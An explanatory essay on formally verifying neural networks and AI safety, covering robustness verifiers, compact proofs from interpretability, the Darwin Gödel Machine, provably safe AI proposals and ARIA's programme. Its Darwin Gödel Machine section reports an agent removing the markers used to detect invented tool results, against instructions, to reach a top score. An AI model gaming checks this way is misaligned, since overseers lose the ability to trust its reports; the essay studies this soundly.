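A neural network computes its output from its inputs and a set of numbers called weights. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with 0, a step called ReLU. The code for this is short, and people could prove it correct with the methods described earlier.

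Suppose a bank decides on loans with a network that has only two weights:

```
score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt
```

Suppose a bank's network scores applicants by multiplying their income and debt by one weight each and adding the results, and the bank lends if the score is above 0. With the weights 1 and −2, the network favours people with high incomes and small debts, but with −1 and 2 it favours people with low incomes and large debts. The code is the same in both cases, and so is its correctness proof, which shows that the code computes this sum for any weights but doesn't cover who gets a loan.

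Yudkowsky's engineers could hope for a proof because they chose a chip design that they understood. Nobody chooses the rule that a real network's weights end up following, because training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce errors on examples.

One could instead treat the weights as part of the program and try to prove something about that particular network. This requires a specification, and most of what people want from an AI has never been formally specified. Nobody has a formal definition of which grids of pixels show a cat. "Do not deceive" is even harder to specify. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a mathematical definition in "Honesty Is the Best Policy" (2023), where deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false that the deceiver doesn't believe. To prove that a large network never does this, people would need to know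 which of its internal numbers amount to a belief or an intention, or find another definition that a verifier could use.

### What network verifiers prove

Most proofs about networks concern a narrower property called local robustness. Given an image that the network classifies correctly, a verifier tries to show that the network gives the same answer for every image whose colour values each differ from the original's by no more than a small amount. This doesn't require a formal definition of "cat", because the correct answer for the original image is already known. But the theorem covers only images that close to the original.

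Testing can't cover even that neighbourhood. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits. Verifiers instead compute bounds that hold for all of them at once. This small network shows how:

```
y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),  where x is between −1 and 1
```

The aim is to prove that y is never above 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound is y ≤ 2. This is too loose because it ignores the fact that both terms can't be large at once. A better method puts a straight line above each term:

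```
ReLU(x)  ≤ (1 + x)/2
ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2
```

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. If the lines are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, such as x ≥ 0 and x < 0. Fifty such splits could produce more than 10^15 cases, so verifiers depend on good bounds to settle most of them early.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well this works. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses both techniques. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. These problems are not a random sample of the networks people use, since researchers design them to suit the competition. The table shows some of the networks.

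| Network | Parameters (weights and constants) | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to chosen pixels don't change the class |
| Generator of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | The vehicle in the image appears at about the requested distance |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to every pixel don't change the class |
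| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten rules |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but it appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. Language models are transformers, and the transformers in the competition had only two or three layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16.

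The specification for ACAS Xu covers more than robustness. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict. The network has just five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so people can state this rule precisely.

The proofs about sentence classifiers come closest to addressing honesty. One of these classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box around the lists for several rewordings of the question. The proof doesn't cover the language model or any rewording outside the box. It also doesn't show that the chatbot would answer truthfully.

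Networks that are easier to verify can be less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one network trained for provable robustness classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. A verifier could prove that 66.0% would still be classified correctly after any change of up to 2 in each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

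These verifiers generally don't produce a proof that a small kernel can check, so users have to trust the whole verifier. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, but α,β-CROWN had one result marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, even though its developers built it in two months using Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while networks run with rounding.

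Some researchers have tried similar methods on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether a small shift in the numbers that represent an input to GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, can change the next word the model predicts. For one size of shift, the method certified that the word would stay the same in 40% of 50 cases. These certificates appear to fall short of proofs, because they depend on a safety factor that the researchers tested by sampling. With a smaller factor, the method certified 54%, but some of its certificates were wrong.

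### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Robustness concerns one input at a time. The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs is to run it on every one, which is possible only for tiny networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

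Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run a model on all of them. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be 69 billion times as many.

The models turned out to use a simple algorithm. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these models, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, and the model then copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 20, 20, 20 and 21, for example, the 21 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 20s combined.

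The attention mechanism takes a weighted average, so a mixture of several smaller numbers can't distort the model's output more than the worst of them could alone. A proof can therefore check far fewer inputs, only those with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), and assume the least favourable order. A still shorter proof checks fewer combinations and assumes the worst about the parts of the model it leaves out.

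| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check fewer combinations and assume the worst about the rest | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the bound it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Understanding the algorithm plays the same role here as a well-chosen lemma. Each proof combines a general mathematical argument with a calculation on the model's weights.

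Proofs about larger models would be much harder because the weights also contain small irregularities that nobody can explain. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an unexplained amount between −1 and 1. If the amounts were random and independent, the total would usually be within about 12 of zero, but a proof that uses only those limits has to allow for a total anywhere from −100 to 100. Gross and colleagues found that such errors can grow from one component to the next until the bound is useless, and some of their short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

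Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. It reports that a better explanation of these networks gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds. With five objects there are only 14,400 pairs, few enough to check directly, so the proofs are more useful for judging the explanation than for showing that the network works.

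People had to write all these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. The paper tries instead to derive the proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's activity using features shared across several layers.

Another approach is to replace the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes software that studies a network trained to add numbers and writes a Python program that does the same. His group then proved in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. The proof is about the extracted algorithm, so people would have to run that instead of the network, or also prove that the two always agree. Holding a conversation may have neither the short algorithm nor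 the one-line specification that addition has.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets agents rewrite their own code and judges the results with tests instead of the proofs that the original Gödel machine required. The first agent consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and code that let the model run commands and edit files. The agents could rewrite this code but not the model's weights.

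In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive and gave it the records of its test attempts. A language model used these records to suggest an improvement, which the agent added to its code. Any new version that still worked and could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Higher-scoring agents were more likely to become parents, especially if they had few descendants.

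On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves a more precise editing tool and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The improvements also helped with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%.

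The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so the archive helped by keeping versions that seemed to be mistakes. When the researchers made the system always build on the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. An AI that rewrites itself without keeping copies would have the same problem.

In the most serious failure, described in the previous section, an agent removed the markers that the researchers used to detect tool results Claude had invented. The agent had been told to leave the markers alone, and it reached the maximum score of 2 after only two changes. An agent that made a partial improvement without cheating scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code because agents cheated this way more often when they could see it.

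The researchers kept one part of the system fixed, the procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive. Later systems give agents more freedom. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

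### Proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers want to require proofs before anyone uses a powerful AI. In "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (2023), Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that people write down what an AI system must and must not do, and that its code come with a proof that it complies. Tamper-resistant hardware would run the code, or carry out a risky action, only after verifying the proof. Similar rules would control changes to the rules themselves. AI would search for the proofs and turn what neural networks have learned into code that people can verify.

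David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general framework in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024). It has three parts, which an AI that schedules power stations can illustrate:

1. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. For example, the AI's schedule may raise the chance of a blackout by at most one in a million compared with doing nothing.
2. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. Here it would cover the power stations, the lines, the demand for electricity and the uncertainty about each.
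3. The verifier checks a proof that the AI's schedule meets the specification in the world model.

If an AI produces a schedule, people can prove properties of the schedule without proving anything about the AI's weights. It doesn't matter how hard the AI is to understand, just as it doesn't matter for a tactic in an interactive theorem prover, because the verifier rejects any schedule without a valid proof. But this works only for outputs that people can specify and model, and a proof about one schedule doesn't cover anything else the AI does.

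When an AI has to react continuously, the proof may require a certificate, such as a quantity that shrinks at every step. Suppose a controller halves a drone's distance x from its target every second. Then x² falls to a quarter each second, so the drone approaches the target from any starting point. For a complicated system, people can train a second network to compute such a quantity, then verify that the quantity always shrinks. One set of problems in the 2026 competition used this method for a simulated drone with four rotors.

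### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In that set of problems, a small network approximates the drone's motion. The theorem applies only to this approximation, which leaves out gusts of wind that could make a real drone crash.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this gap is far wider for the dangers that worry people most. He says that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some proposals call for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

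Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious difficulties. But he argued that the coming decade will probably bring much more powerful adversaries, which makes strong guarantees more necessary. He also expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics, which could make those guarantees easier to obtain.

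Progress since then, such as the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, supports Omohundro's prediction about mathematics but doesn't answer Dickson's point about data. A better prover can derive more from a model of a cell or a city, but it can't supply measurements that nobody has made. A world model can allow for ignorance by using wide ranges instead of exact values, but if the ranges are too wide, the proof may rule out every useful action. Dickson's objection is weakest for systems that people design, such as chips and software, and strongest for biology and human behaviour.

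### ARIA's programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas, has moved toward systems that are easier to model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the £59 million programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it.

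Nora Ammann has since become director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In the revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications such as energy and supply chains, though existing projects will finish.

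The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove the security of real software and hardware, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its plan still includes methods for verifying neural controllers. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so part of the money goes into tools that help people review those.

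### Proofs about the software around an AI

ARIA's cybersecurity projects mostly concern ordinary software, and a proof that an AI-written program is correct doesn't show that the AI is safe. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to build verified software but says this work is no substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks people who used only such tools couldn't compete with those who used generally capable AI.

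Proofs about software can still limit what an AI can do, and one of ARIA's aims is to contain AI agents. On a suitably configured system, the seL4 integrity theorem would cover an AI agent like any other program, however large its network and whatever its goals. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent stays within the permissions people set. If the agent has permission to send email, the theorem doesn't rule out fraudulent messages.

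The same division applies to an AI that rewrites its own code. "Every use of a tool leaves a marker in the log" is a precise statement about ordinary code. If the Darwin Gödel Machine had required a proof of this statement for each new version, it would have rejected the agent that removed the markers. Such a proof would not have shown that Claude had stopped inventing results, because that depends on Claude's weights.
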